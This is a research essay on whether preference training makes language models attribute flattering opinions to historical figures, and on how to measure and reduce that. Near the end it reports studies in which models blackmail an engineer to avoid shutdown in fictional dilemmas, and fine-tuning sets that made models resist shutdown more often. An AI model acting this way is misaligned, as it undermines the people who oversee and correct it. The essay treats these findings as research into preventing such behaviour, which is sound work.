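| Finished base model | 100 billion selected tokens, then long documents | Assistant-style text mixed into the selection |
| Imitation model | Example answers | The example answers |
| DPO model | About 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers | Preference training |
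| Finished assistant | Reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that pass a check | The later rewards |

The early base model matters because the official base model was already trained on a good deal of text that looks like an assistant's. Ai2 included instructions and worked reasoning in the second stage to prepare the model for later tuning.

Tülu 3, which Ai2 built on Meta's Llama 3.1, also has public checkpoints from before and after DPO. Ettinger and colleagues name Marin, Apertus and K2-V2 as other families with open data. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) covers only Olmo and Tülu, because few developers publish both the checkpoints and the preference data.

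A researcher starting now would still do best with Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, though both are much weaker than the leading commercial models. A December 2025 update to Ai2's launch announcement, *Olmo 3*, added a larger chat model, Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B. Olmicro, released on 30 November 2026, includes 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, but according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* it consists of five base models, so there is no preference training to study. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, published the next day, presents a small agent for online research, not a new general assistant.

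A serious drawback of using Olmo 3 for this comparison is that people didn't choose the better answers in its preference data. For about half of the pairs, Ai2 took one answer from a large Qwen model and one from a tiny Qwen model, and labelled the large model's answer as better without comparing them. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 judged the answers. If Olmo 3 didn't flatter historical figures more after DPO, that would show that this recipe doesn't increase flattery, but training on human choices still might. Researchers could test that by training fresh copies of the imitation model on human choices, such as those in HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena.

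### What two comparisons found about sycophancy

Blank and colleagues asked Olmo 3 7B 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answers in 11 different ways, such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after it, and later training made little difference. In the official Tülu 3 8B, however, the rate fell slightly after DPO. The effect of preference training on sycophancy evidently varies between models, and its effect on flattery of historical figures may vary too.

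They then ran controls that a study of flattery should copy. They trained the imitation model on the half of the data that came from the two Qwen models, and its rate rose to 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%. When they trained the model to imitate only the preferred answers from the full data, sycophancy rose by less than half as much as under DPO. Much of the effect therefore came from the contrast between the preferred and rejected answers, not from the prompts or extra training alone.

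The preference data didn't look sycophantic, since a language model found agreement with the user in 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. Blank and colleagues traced the problem to the models that wrote the answers. The large Qwen model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the tiny one, and training on pairs of their answers that seemed harmless apparently passed this difference to Olmo. If flattery of historical figures can spread in the same way, a developer could find no flattering descriptions of Davis in the preference data and still end up with a model that produces them.

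Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested a much larger set of models, with 741 checkpoints from 30 lines. They used short moral stories, such as one in which someone bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", into the conversation in advance so that every checkpoint started from the same position. Then the user disagreed, and the model gave a second verdict.

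In most model families, the models already gave way to the user before they were tuned as assistants. At first, disagreement raised the chance that Olmo 3 7B would change its verdict by 24 percentage points more than a neutral remark did. The figure was 59 points soon after Ai2 introduced selected text that included instructions. Later training made some models more likely to give way and others less, typically by about 11 points. It made the chat version of Olmo 3 7B somewhat less likely to give way than its base model, and the reasoning version more likely.

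That doesn't necessarily conflict with the jump from 12% to 32%, because the two studies measured different things. Blank and colleagues tested facts and looked only at the DPO step, while Huang and Cai tested moral verdicts and compared the base model with the finished one. A comparison of the base and finished models also may not show a rise at one stage if there was a fall at another.

Averages can hide changes too. Hermes 3 and Meta's own chat model both come from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. When the user disagreed about the peanut story, the chance of a changed verdict rose from 12% to 94% for Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% for Meta's model. Huang and Cai found that a model's later training mostly determines which questions it gives way on, and that a model with the same base but different tuning is a poor guide. Preference training could likewise make a model kinder to Davis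 and harsher to Lincoln without changing its overall flattery skew, so a study should report results for each figure separately.

### Choosing people and questions

The list of figures should include people with good reputations and people with bad ones, because copying and guessing would probably make the first group look better and the second look worse. It should also include some obscure people, whose names are less likely to make a model overconfident.

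Besides choosing a good mix of people, researchers should ask about equal numbers of admirable and discreditable opinions for each person, because nearly every mistake about a discreditable opinion will flatter the person and nearly every mistake about an admirable one will make them look worse. For example, Abraham Lincoln wrote in 1864 that if slavery is not wrong, nothing is wrong, but in 1858 he denied any purpose of introducing political equality. Henry Ford published anti-Jewish articles, but he also paid for a voyage to Europe in 1915 to try to end the First World War.

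The questions should include documented, silent and anachronistic ones. Historians would have to take particular care with the silent questions, choosing people whose papers are published and searchable and recording where they searched. The table shows how researchers might code answers to two questions, assuming that a thorough search finds no statement by Martin Luther King about laws against gay sex.

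| Code | Documented: did Lincoln favour political equality in 1858? | Silent: what did King think of laws against gay sex? |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering error | He favoured it | He wanted them repealed |
| Damaging error | He thought Black people had no natural rights | He wanted them enforced |
| Correct | He denied any such purpose | He left no known opinion |
| Abstention | The record doesn't say | Counts as correct |

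A wrong date would be an error, but it would make the figure look neither better nor worse, so it doesn't count toward the skew. Sanitized answers need a separate code.

The questions must not hint at the answer the user hopes for, or the test will measure sycophancy again. Researchers should also ask each question both about the person and in role-play, to see whether any flattery appears only in role-play. They should use several wordings of each question and collect many samples.

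### Asking a base model fairly

Huang and Cai prompted models at every training stage with plain lines labelled "User" and "Assistant", so the prompt didn't change along with the model. Any model can continue such lines, whereas the special markers that set off a user's turn in a chat mean little to a base model that has never seen them. Huang and Cai also flagged checkpoints that failed an easy test with known answers. A study of flattery should test the finished assistant in its normal chat format too, because some of their finished models behaved quite differently there.

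A few worked examples at the start of the prompt would help a base model give short answers, but they could also bias it. If the examples describe three reformers with admirable opinions, the model will probably attribute admirable opinions to the next person too. The examples should cover people who aren't in the test and include both good and bad opinions, and in at least one the answer should be that the person left no record of an opinion.

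The study also needs a baseline. At an early checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B, the model abandoned the verdict that Huang and Cai had written for it 46% of the time even when the user made only a neutral remark. Without the neutral remarks as a baseline, they would have mistaken this instability for sycophancy. A test of flattery could use the comparison between Davis and an unnamed senator from Mississippi as its baseline. If a base model attributes the same opinions about slavery to both men, it probably isn't using information specific to Davis.

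Even with a good prompt, a base model's answers may understate what it has learned. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, asked the vintage model Talkie about events from before its cut-off date. The base version answered 2.9% correctly by their stricter standard, and the tuned version 34.5%. This gain probably came more from learning how to answer questions than from learning history. Researchers should therefore compare the preference-trained model mainly with the imitation model, and use the base model as background, so that they don't attribute such a gain to preference training.

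### Scoring fixed answers

Getting a base model to answer questions can be a problem, so researchers can instead write the answers themselves and measure how likely each checkpoint is to produce them. They can use the same matched flattering, accurate and damaging answers that would test a reward model.

With DPO, this also gives them a reward model for free, because the trained model implies one:

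r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π₀ is the model before DPO and π is the model after it. The formula leaves out a term that is the same for every answer to a given question, so it can only be used to compare answers to the same question.

Suppose DPO raises the probability of the flattering answer about Lincoln from 0.0004 to 0.0012, and that of the accurate answer from 0.0010 to 0.0012. The first has tripled and the second has grown by a fifth, so the flattering answer is 2.5 times as likely, relative to the accurate one, as it was before. If the damaging answer also became more likely relative to the accurate one, the training would have made the model less accurate in general. If its relative probability fell instead, the training would have favoured flattering answers in particular.

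A model might never produce the sentences that the researchers wrote, so this method should supplement a count of the model's own answers.

### Keeping the judge's values out

A language model is the obvious choice to classify the thousands of answers, but its classifications could depend on what it has learned about Davis or Lincoln, just as a human grader's can depend on their sense of the period.

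The best protection is to leave the judge little to decide. Before anyone sees an answer, historians should write down what the record supports, with quotations, and list the opinions a model might plausibly attribute to the person. The judge then picks the listed opinion that best matches the answer. Researchers can also replace the name with "this person" so that the judge can't rely on the person's reputation, although long answers will often reveal who it is.

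Which opinions count as flattering depends on present-day values, and the judge shouldn't decide that either. Researchers could show pairs of opinions to a panel of people with different politics and ask which opinion in each pair would make someone look better. When calculating the skew, they should leave out questions that divide the panel, as questions about trade unions probably would.

Some bias will remain, and researchers can measure it by planting answers whose codes they already know. Suppose the judge catches 95% of planted damaging errors but only 80% of flattering ones. If a model made 20 errors of each kind, the judge would report 19 damaging and 16 flattering, giving a skew of −0.09 when the true skew is zero. Researchers can then use the two rates to correct the counts.

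Grading should also be blind to which checkpoint wrote each answer, which is difficult because tuned models write more neatly. Having a separate program summarize each answer in one plain sentence would help. Using judges from several companies and having historians recheck a sample would also help. Luo and colleagues used one Gemini model to choose the events they asked about and to grade the answers, and they acknowledge that this biased their results towards events within Gemini's knowledge.

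### Why one number is not enough

Suppose researchers put 100 questions to the imitation model and the DPO model, with these invented results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering errors | 22 | 20 |
| Damaging errors | 18 | 5 |
| Correct answers | 50 | 60 |
| Abstentions | 10 | 15 |

The flattery skew rises from (22 − 18) / (22 + 18) = 0.10 before preference training to (20 − 5) / (20 + 5) = 0.60 afterwards.

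After preference training, fabrication errors fell from 40 to 25, but the share that were flattering rose from 55% to 80%. Damaging errors dropped from 18 to 5, while flattering ones dropped only from 22 to 20. In this comparison, training therefore tilted the errors towards flattery without increasing the number of flattering opinions invented. Reporting only the total or only the skew could mislead readers, so a fair account needs both.

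It also matters whether the damaging errors were replaced by correct answers or by abstentions. If the model now answers correctly, it has become more accurate, but only where the correction favors the historical figure. If it now abstains, it may have learned only to withhold unflattering answers.

The rise could still come from the tuned model giving its most likely answers more consistently. To check, researchers could lower the imitation model's temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, until its answers vary as little as the DPO model's. If its skew also rose to about 0.60, greater consistency would be enough to explain the rise, without assuming that anyone preferred flattering answers.

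The estimated rise in skew is also uncertain because the skew is calculated only from the errors, and there are few of them. If the errors are independent, 40 before training and 25 after give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.94 for the rise of 0.50. Ten times as many questions would narrow it to roughly 0.36 to 0.64. But ten questions about Lincoln aren't really independent, so a convincing study would need many historical figures as well as many questions.

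### Talkie and its modern twin

Existing vintage models allow a partial test. Talkie, the model whose answers lowered readers' opinion of the past, was trained on text from no later than 1930. If the tuned version attributed a more recent opinion to Lincoln and the base version didn't, the tuning would be the likely cause.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, explain that they avoided ordinary chat data because it would have given the model modern knowledge and modern ideas of how an assistant should behave. They tuned it in three steps:

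1. They turned etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar old books into questions and answers for the model to imitate.
2. They had the model answer new prompts and used DPO to favour the answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged better. Claude's average rating for how well the model followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
3. They had it imitate selected conversations between Claude Opus 4.6 and Talkie, to smooth out its remaining faults.

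Levine and colleagues concede that feedback from an AI "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". After training with such feedback, an earlier, smaller version spoke in listicles, the numbered lists common in web articles. It apparently picked up this habit from the modern AI judge, since it could hardly have learned it from its old books.

This is evidence that preference training can make a model sound more modern, but the change was in style. Claude was rating how well the model followed instructions, and a judge that prefers tidy lists won't necessarily prefer answers in which Davis repents. Levine and colleagues don't report whether the model's moral opinions, or the opinions it attributed to anyone, changed during tuning.

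Outsiders can test part of this. The project's Hugging Face page, talkie-lm, has the base model, the tuned model and the modern twin, which has the same design and used the same amount of computation but was trained on web text. Comparing the two base models would show whether training on more recent writing makes a model portray Lincoln as more saintly. Comparing the old base model with its tuned version would show the combined effect of all three tuning steps, but the page has no checkpoint from just before DPO and no tuned version of the twin. These tests would also have to exclude King, who was a toddler at the training text's cutoff date.

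### Two ways to tune without a modern judge

Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern language out of the tuning altogether. Their TypewriterLM has about seven billion parameters, roughly half as many as Talkie, and was trained on English texts published between 1700 and 1913. Every answer used for tuning had to consist of words from a particular old passage, apart from common words such as "the" and "this", and a program removed any answer that broke this rule. They tuned one version on about 1,000 examples, with questions written by Claude Opus and checked by people, and another on 287,860 examples, with questions written by a version of the vintage model.

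TypewriterLM had no preference training, and its answers could contain few expressions that a writer of 1913 would not have known. Modern taste could still have influenced it, because a language model ranked or filtered the training examples for quality, and a rule about words doesn't control which old sentences are kept.

If Talkie gave Lincoln modern opinions and TypewriterLM did not, the reason could be preference training, but it could also be that TypewriterLM is smaller and was trained on about a fifth as much text, ending 17 years earlier. A cleaner test would be to tune a single vintage base model twice with DPO, using the same prompts but a modern judge the first time and a vintage one the second. Any difference in how the two versions portrayed Lincoln would then come from the judges. Levine and colleagues hope to use their own vintage base models as judges, which would make this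 test possible.

The third project is Ranke-4B, a family of models from the University of Zurich. Its makers, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, write in *History LLMs* that they pretrain and tune the models only on texts from before each cut-off date. They argue that no prompt can fully remove hindsight from a modern model, just as a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement cannot forget the war that followed. SourcePulse's *history-llms by DGoettlich*, a summary of the project's code page, gives the aim as "uncontaminated bootstrapping", which means teaching the model to converse with as little change as possible to the value judgments it learned from old texts.

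That is the right aim for studying attributed opinions. The planned cut-off dates, which include 1913 and 1929, would also be useful, because Ford began publishing his anti-Jewish articles in 1920. The 1913 model's training data should cover him only as a carmaker, and the 1929 model's should include both the articles and his apology.

### What year does a vintage model think it is?

Benjamin Breen, a historian who tested Talkie before its release, asked 100 copies of it what year it was. The median answer was around 1860. He reports in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that one reply named Buchanan as the American president and Lincoln as his likely successor, while another might name Herbert Hoover, who was in office in 1930. Breen concludes that the model has no single date and draws on ideas from across the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

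A model's answer about Lincoln could reflect the arguments of 1860, when much of the country feared him, or those of the 1920s, when the Lincoln Memorial opened. To test what a model says about him, researchers would have to state a date in the prompt and check that the answer fits that date.

Breen also noticed that tuning made Talkie sound older. He writes that the base model has a good knowledge of the 1920s, but the chat version sounds closer to late Victorian, which he attributes to the etiquette manuals. A change that appears only after tuning may therefore come from the example answers rather than from preference training.

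He is sceptical of simulated historical figures in general. A modern chatbot told to act like Lincoln will use some old-fashioned words, but "underneath the top hat it remains a 2026 chatbot". Vintage models have a more authentic voice, but they have no more information about Lincoln's private thoughts than anyone who has read the published record. When asked about those thoughts, they will write historical fiction, which a researcher cannot mark right or wrong.

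### Later text in old collections

A vintage model is useful for this purpose only if its training text is old. An earlier version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his New Deal laws. The released version can state a few facts about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later information can enter the training text through modern introductions and footnotes in reprinted books, or through library records with the wrong date.

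Luo and colleagues found that the tuned Talkie showed some knowledge of 0.9% of the later events they asked about, and the TypewriterLM versions between 0.3% and 0.6%. These rates are low, but the models also showed knowledge of few earlier events, so the test may miss some of the later material that leaked in. Luo and colleagues also warn that social values from after 1913 could have entered the text without their tests showing it. Such values are harder to test for than knowledge of events, because no question as simple as asking for a war's date can show whether a model's view of Lincoln comes from 1910 or 1965.

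Later text is hard to remove even with a careful search. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) built a model of classical Chinese from text that was meant to stop at 1840. Liu first dated books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines, but this method confused the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, with the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Liu redated the books, removed the late ones and then checked for remaining later text using signs that the cleaning hadn't relied on. This search found at least four books that seemed to date from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924.

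None of Liu's tests on the finished model had revealed this material. The model also predicted historical events less accurately from about the 1820s onwards, though with no sharp boundary, because the court chronicles that supplied much of its history ended in 1820.

If a vintage model attributed a surprisingly modern opinion to Lincoln, a researcher would have to search the training text before concluding that the tuning caused it. Luo and colleagues have released their training text and have already traced one leak of later material into it. TypewriterLM produced information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 because library records for some journals gave only the year the series began, so later volumes were mistaken for old ones.

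## Training changes that could reduce flattering attributions

Developers could try to reduce flattering attributions before anyone knows what causes them, but each remedy suits some causes better than others. Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance should help if it invents opinions for Abraham Lincoln on subjects he never mentioned. This reward will help less if the model has learned a legend about him so well that it repeats it confidently.

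| Suspected cause | Remedy | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Rewards for abstaining | General factual questions |
| Raters prefer flattering answers | A penalty on those answers | Theory, and tests of agreement with users |
| Raters don't know the record | Showing them the primary source | Related reading tests |
| The model doesn't know the record | Retrieving the person's writings, or training on them | General factual questions, and the essays of Lu Xun |
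| Softened role-play | Training on the reasons for accurate portrayal | Misconduct by AI agents |
| Any of these | Having the model criticise its draft | Preparation of training data |

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues attributed much of models' guessing to tests that score abstaining no better than a wrong answer. The obvious fix is to change the scoring. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average, so answering scores better than abstaining only when p is above one half.

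Their training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, then makes answers with positive results more likely. Suppose a model answers eight times what Lincoln thought about an issue on which he left no record, inventing an opinion six times and abstaining twice. If every answer that isn't correct earns −1, all eight get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The three-way reward gives each abstention 0 and each invention −1, for an average of −0.75. After dividing by the standard deviation, the abstentions score +1.73 and the inventions −0.58, so training makes abstaining more likely.

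Wei and colleagues tried this on four sets of factual questions. The table gives the average results for Llama 3.1 8B without access to documents.

| Training added | Wrong | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 32.1% | 14.8% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.3% | 36.7% | 0% |
| Imitating "I don't know" | 33.5% | 19.9% | 46.6% |
| Three-way reward | 20.5% | 31.0% | 48.5% |

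For the imitation method, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the target answer to "I don't know" if all of them were wrong. This reduced errors, but the model also lost over a third of its correct answers. The three-way reward reduced errors further and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

Developers can also adjust how confident a model must be before it answers. *TIAR* (2026) describes a scheme in which the user picks a level t between 0 and 1, and the model receives a reward of 2t − 1 for abstaining. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the answer's probability of being correct is above t. A school could set t at 0.9 to favor abstention unless that probability is above 90%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate abstention rewards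 reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Too much abstention is a danger, though. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when a model's groups of answers often contain only errors and abstentions. In such a group, abstaining is reinforced as long as it earns more than an error. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes that reinforcement equally strong whether the reward for abstaining is large or small. The model can then stop attempting questions it might have learned to answer. Such a model might say that the record doesn't settle what Jefferson Davis thought of slavery, which would protect his reputation.

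*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a paper on models that search for information, varies the reward for abstaining by question. The reward is roughly one minus the model's estimated chance of answering correctly, less a penalty meant to keep training from collapsing. A model that usually answers questions about Davis correctly would therefore gain little by abstaining on them.

Abstaining should earn +1, not 0, when the historical record doesn't show what the person thought, because it is then the correct answer. Wei and colleagues explored a variant that gives +1 for abstaining on questions beyond the model's knowledge. For historical opinions, the label marking a question as unanswerable would have to come from historians who had searched the person's papers, not from the model's own failures.

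None of these rewards distinguishes flattering errors from damaging ones. If abstention halved both, 22 flattering and 18 damaging errors would become 11 and 9, and the flattery skew would stay at 0.10. The skew could also rise, because popular legends tend to flatter admired people and a model will probably be more confident in a legend than in an obscure slander. If abstention removed 12 of the 18 damaging errors and only 4 of the 22 flattering ones, the skew would rise to 0.50, even though the model would make fewer errors of both kinds.

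Another approach is to ask the model for its confidence, q, as a number from 0 to 1 and subtract (q − c)² from its reward, where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model does best on average by reporting its true chance of being right. This would be useful where historians have some evidence but disagree about it. It is less suitable where they have none, since "Lincoln supported animal rights, 15% confidence" still attributes an opinion to him.

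### Lincoln at Ottawa, with two changes to preference training

Rewarding abstention won't help much if a later round of preference training rewards flattery again. Shapira and colleagues, who proved a theorem about when preference training makes a behaviour more common, also derived a correction. It gives the model closest in Kullback-Leibler divergence to the one ordinary preference training would have produced, out of all models no more sycophantic than the starting model. A developer can get this model by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a user's false belief.

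The same mathematics works for flattering attributions. In the notation used earlier for the theorem, the penalty is:

λ = β ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

Here m₁ is the average multiplier of the flattering answers and m₀ is the average multiplier of all the others. The penalty lowers m₁ to m₀, so training no longer favours either group. If training would have made flattering answers rarer without the penalty, the penalty is zero.

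In the invented example about whether Lincoln wanted political equality in 1858, m₁ was 7.39, m₀ was 2.02 and β was 0.5, so λ is 0.65. Subtracting λ lowers the flattering answer's reward from 1.0 to 0.35, slightly below the accurate answer's 0.4.

The other change is to show raters the sentence from Ottawa in which Lincoln denied any purpose of introducing political and social equality, with its date, next to the two answers they are comparing. If they then chose the accurate answer over either of the others 80% of the time, the gap would be 1.39 points. With β at 0.5, the weight of each of the other answers relative to the accurate one would fall to a sixteenth of its previous value.

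| Answer | Before training | Ordinary preference training | With the penalty | With the source shown to raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 30% | 61% | 30% | 4% |
| Accurate | 50% | 31% | 55% | 94% |
| "No record" | 20% | 8% | 15% | 2% |

The penalty stops preference training from adding flattery, as intended, but leaves in place the 30% that the model had already picked up from its training text or example answers. Showing the source does much better, though only because of the assumed 80%, which nobody has measured.

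Raters may not use a source so well. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, readers had the relevant passage, and RLHF still made them accept more wrong answers. Those passages were long, and a rater who sees one decisive sentence has an easier job, but the ratings then depend on which sentence someone else chose. For example, raters would reward answers that portray Henry Ford as contrite if they saw only his 1927 apology, but would mark down any mention of the apology if they saw only his articles.

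Giving raters sources also wouldn't settle every comparison between answers. A rater can read Davis's own defence of slavery and still reject an answer that voices it, because the defence is repellent. Developers would have to ask raters to judge accuracy separately from tone. Where a figure left no recorded opinion on a question, raters would need a note from a historian who searched and found nothing, with a list of the places searched.

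Shapira and colleagues call their analysis of the penalty theoretical, although they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy. Setting a separate penalty for every question would take too many resources and might not carry over to new questions, so they also derive a single penalty that holds the average across questions steady. With a single penalty, flattery of Davis could rise while flattery of Lincoln fell.

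Training also needs a program that recognises the unwanted answers, and the model may learn to exploit that program's mistakes. False flattery is harder to detect than agreement with the user, because the program must check the answer against the historical record, whereas detecting agreement only requires comparing the answer with the user's claim. A crude detector that flagged favourable wording would penalise the true statement that Martin Luther King saw nothing morally wrong with interracial marriage.

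### Supplying the person's own words

If a model doesn't know what someone wrote, the developer can give it a tool that searches that person's writings. In this method, called retrieval, the tool finds passages that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

Wei and colleagues tested their models with and without retrieved documents. For the Llama model with no added training, documents raised correct answers from 32.1% to 37.7%, mainly because the model abstained less. Wrong answers barely changed, going from 53.1% to 54.1%. In a Qwen model of similar size, documents reduced wrong answers from 61.4% to 46.5%. Retrieval doesn't teach a model what to do when the facts are missing, and Llama did best when documents were combined with the three-way reward, with 44.4% correct and 18.8% wrong.

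Searching for opinions is also harder than searching for dates. Neither King's reply to the boy who wrote to his column nor the boy's letter uses the word "homosexual", so a keyword search could miss the exchange and report that King never addressed the subject. Stanford's catalogue indexes the draft under that word, so a tool that also searched the catalogue would find it. Similarly, a search for Lincoln and "equality" could return his praise of the Declaration of Independence without the passage from Ottawa, and the answer would flatter him even though each quotation was genuine. Search tools for this purpose should look for passages on both sides of a question.

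Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small specialised set of text, puts the writings into the model itself. In *Beyond Profile*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 638 essays by Lu Xun, the Chinese essayist and critic who died in 1936, and called the result CharacterBot. They first trained it to predict the text of the essays, along with versions rewritten in the third person ("Lu Xun discusses...") to make explicit whose views they were. They then used exercises that GPT-4o wrote from the essays to train it to answer multiple-choice questions about his opinions, answer open questions as him, and rewrite plain sentences in his style.

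CharacterBot chose the right opinion 88.0% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the original Qwen model and 73.4% for GPT-4o. One question was why literature in China had not changed much. GPT-4o chose the influence of old-school figures, a plausible guess at a reformer's opinion. CharacterBot chose the essay's reason, that no real revolution or progress had been behind the literature. On open questions, a language-model judge gave CharacterBot and GPT-4o the same average for content, 3.214 out of 5, while two human judges preferred CharacterBot by 3.758 to 3.492.

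This is direct evidence that fine-tuning can improve answers about a historical figure's documented opinions. However, the training data included all the essays, and the researchers split the questions at random into training and test sets, so the training questions probably covered the same essays as the test questions. Wang and colleagues also didn't record whether the wrong answers made Lu Xun look better or worse.

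CharacterBot's design could even make the model worse at handling questions that the historical record doesn't answer. Every multiple-choice question had one right answer, every open question came from an essay that answered it, and the questions addressed the model as "you", so CharacterBot was trained to always give an opinion. A version for Lincoln would need examples in which the right answer is that he left no known view.

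*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for care with question-and-answer training. When Anthropic taught models the contents of Claude's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, the models recalled more and made up less after training on ordinary documents than on chats containing the same information. The researchers suspect that a model treats chat examples partly as lessons in how the assistant behaves. If the assistant in those examples asserts things the model has never learned, the model may pick up a habit of fabricating answers on that topic.

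Developers also have to choose the writings carefully. A model fine-tuned to speak as Jefferson Davis, mainly on his 1881 memoir, would give the account of slavery that he wanted posterity to accept. The training set should also include his speeches from before and during the Civil War, labeled with their dates.

### Small training sets with large side effects

A small amount of training text can make a model behave as if it lived in another century. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on outdated names for birds made it behave more generally as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, then built a system that automatically searches for training sets with this kind of side effect. Each set had about 150 questions and answers, written to look like ordinary training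 data. A nineteenth-century persona was one of eight behaviours they tried to produce.

The researchers found the sets by training a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, then trained five other Qwen and Llama models on the same sets. Of the sets that produced the nineteenth-century persona, 85% also raised its frequency in all five. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when they repeated the training. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters. Even so, a small set of examples may be enough to remove a model's modern manner. The cheap fine-tuning of GPT-4o-mini on passages from around 1914 also suggests this.

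A general nineteenth-century persona, though, could make a model answer the same way for Davis and for the abolitionist Garrison. It could also affect answers outside role-play, so a model asked for a factual account of Davis might write it with the assumptions of 1860.

Side effects like these are hard to spot in advance. Ye and colleagues showed 21 machine-learning researchers sets for all eight behaviours. In 63% of trials, the researchers correctly named a behaviour that a set produced, compared with 50% for random guessing. Most sets changed more than one behaviour. Many made models resist being shut down more often, probably because the training made them engage with questions they had previously met with disclaimers or stock refusals. Fine-tuning on Lincoln's letters might similarly make a model less likely to admit ignorance. This is a guess, but developers could easily check it by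 asking the model the same silent questions before and after fine-tuning.

### Portraying a view without endorsing it

A model that can accurately describe Davis's beliefs may still soften them in role-play because it has learned to avoid hateful speech. The direct remedy is to train it on accurate portrayals of Davis and other bigots. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that explaining the reasons for portraying them accurately would work better.

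The researchers were trying to stop models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse, apparently because that model was bad at identifying good behaviour in these situations. The researchers then generated new examples in which the assistant reasoned openly about its values before declining to misbehave, and misconduct fell to about 3%.

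The best result came from examples quite different from the test, in which a user faced an ethical problem and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Training on this set cut misconduct to about 1%, matching the result from a set 28 times larger made from dilemmas like those in the test. The resulting model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour.

A comparable training set for role-play could consist of conversations with teachers, novelists and museum staff. A curator might ask whether a simulated Davis should defend slavery. The assistant would explain that an actor who speaks a villain's lines doesn't endorse them, that visitors will learn something false if Davis repents, and that the museum can answer him in its own voice. Other conversations should cover requests the model should decline, such as one for Himmler's speeches as recruitment material. The developer would then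 test the model on role-play with historical figures who were not in the training data.

Nobody seems to have tried this, and role-play complicates it. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the model had learned good behaviour partly as a trait of one character. A simulated Lincoln differs from that character even more than a renamed AI does. The developer wants the model to keep the assistant's honesty about the record when it plays Lincoln, but not the assistant's modern opinions or manners, and training may not separate these neatly.

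### How far the lesson might carry

Evidence conflicts on whether alignment training, which aims to give models good values and behaviour, generalizes to situations unlike its training examples. In May, Kutasov and colleagues reported that training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs improved behaviour on unrelated tests, and that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But in December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Because Lindsey also works at Anthropic and was writing after the May results, his assessment is a reason to be less optimistic about them.

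OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a clearer failure. OpenAI trained a model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before the final stages of training. The choice of documents made little difference on more realistic tests of chats and agents. OpenAI called these early negative results and remained hopeful about other versions of the method. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

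Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report more encouraging results for specific faults. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods for ten problems, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on larger models. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

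All ten problems already had public benchmarks, but false flattery of historical figures has none. If researchers built a test using named people and their documented opinions, automated methods might find a remedy fairly quickly. The remedy would still need checking on new people and periods, because a model can learn to pass a particular test. For example, training Claude directly on the fictional dilemmas lowered its misconduct on them without improving its results in separate audits.

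For role-play, then, it is reasonable to expect training on reasons to generalize further than training on corrected Davis speeches. But it would be rash to assume, without testing, that it generalizes from Davis to every bigot or from English to other languages.

### Checking a draft

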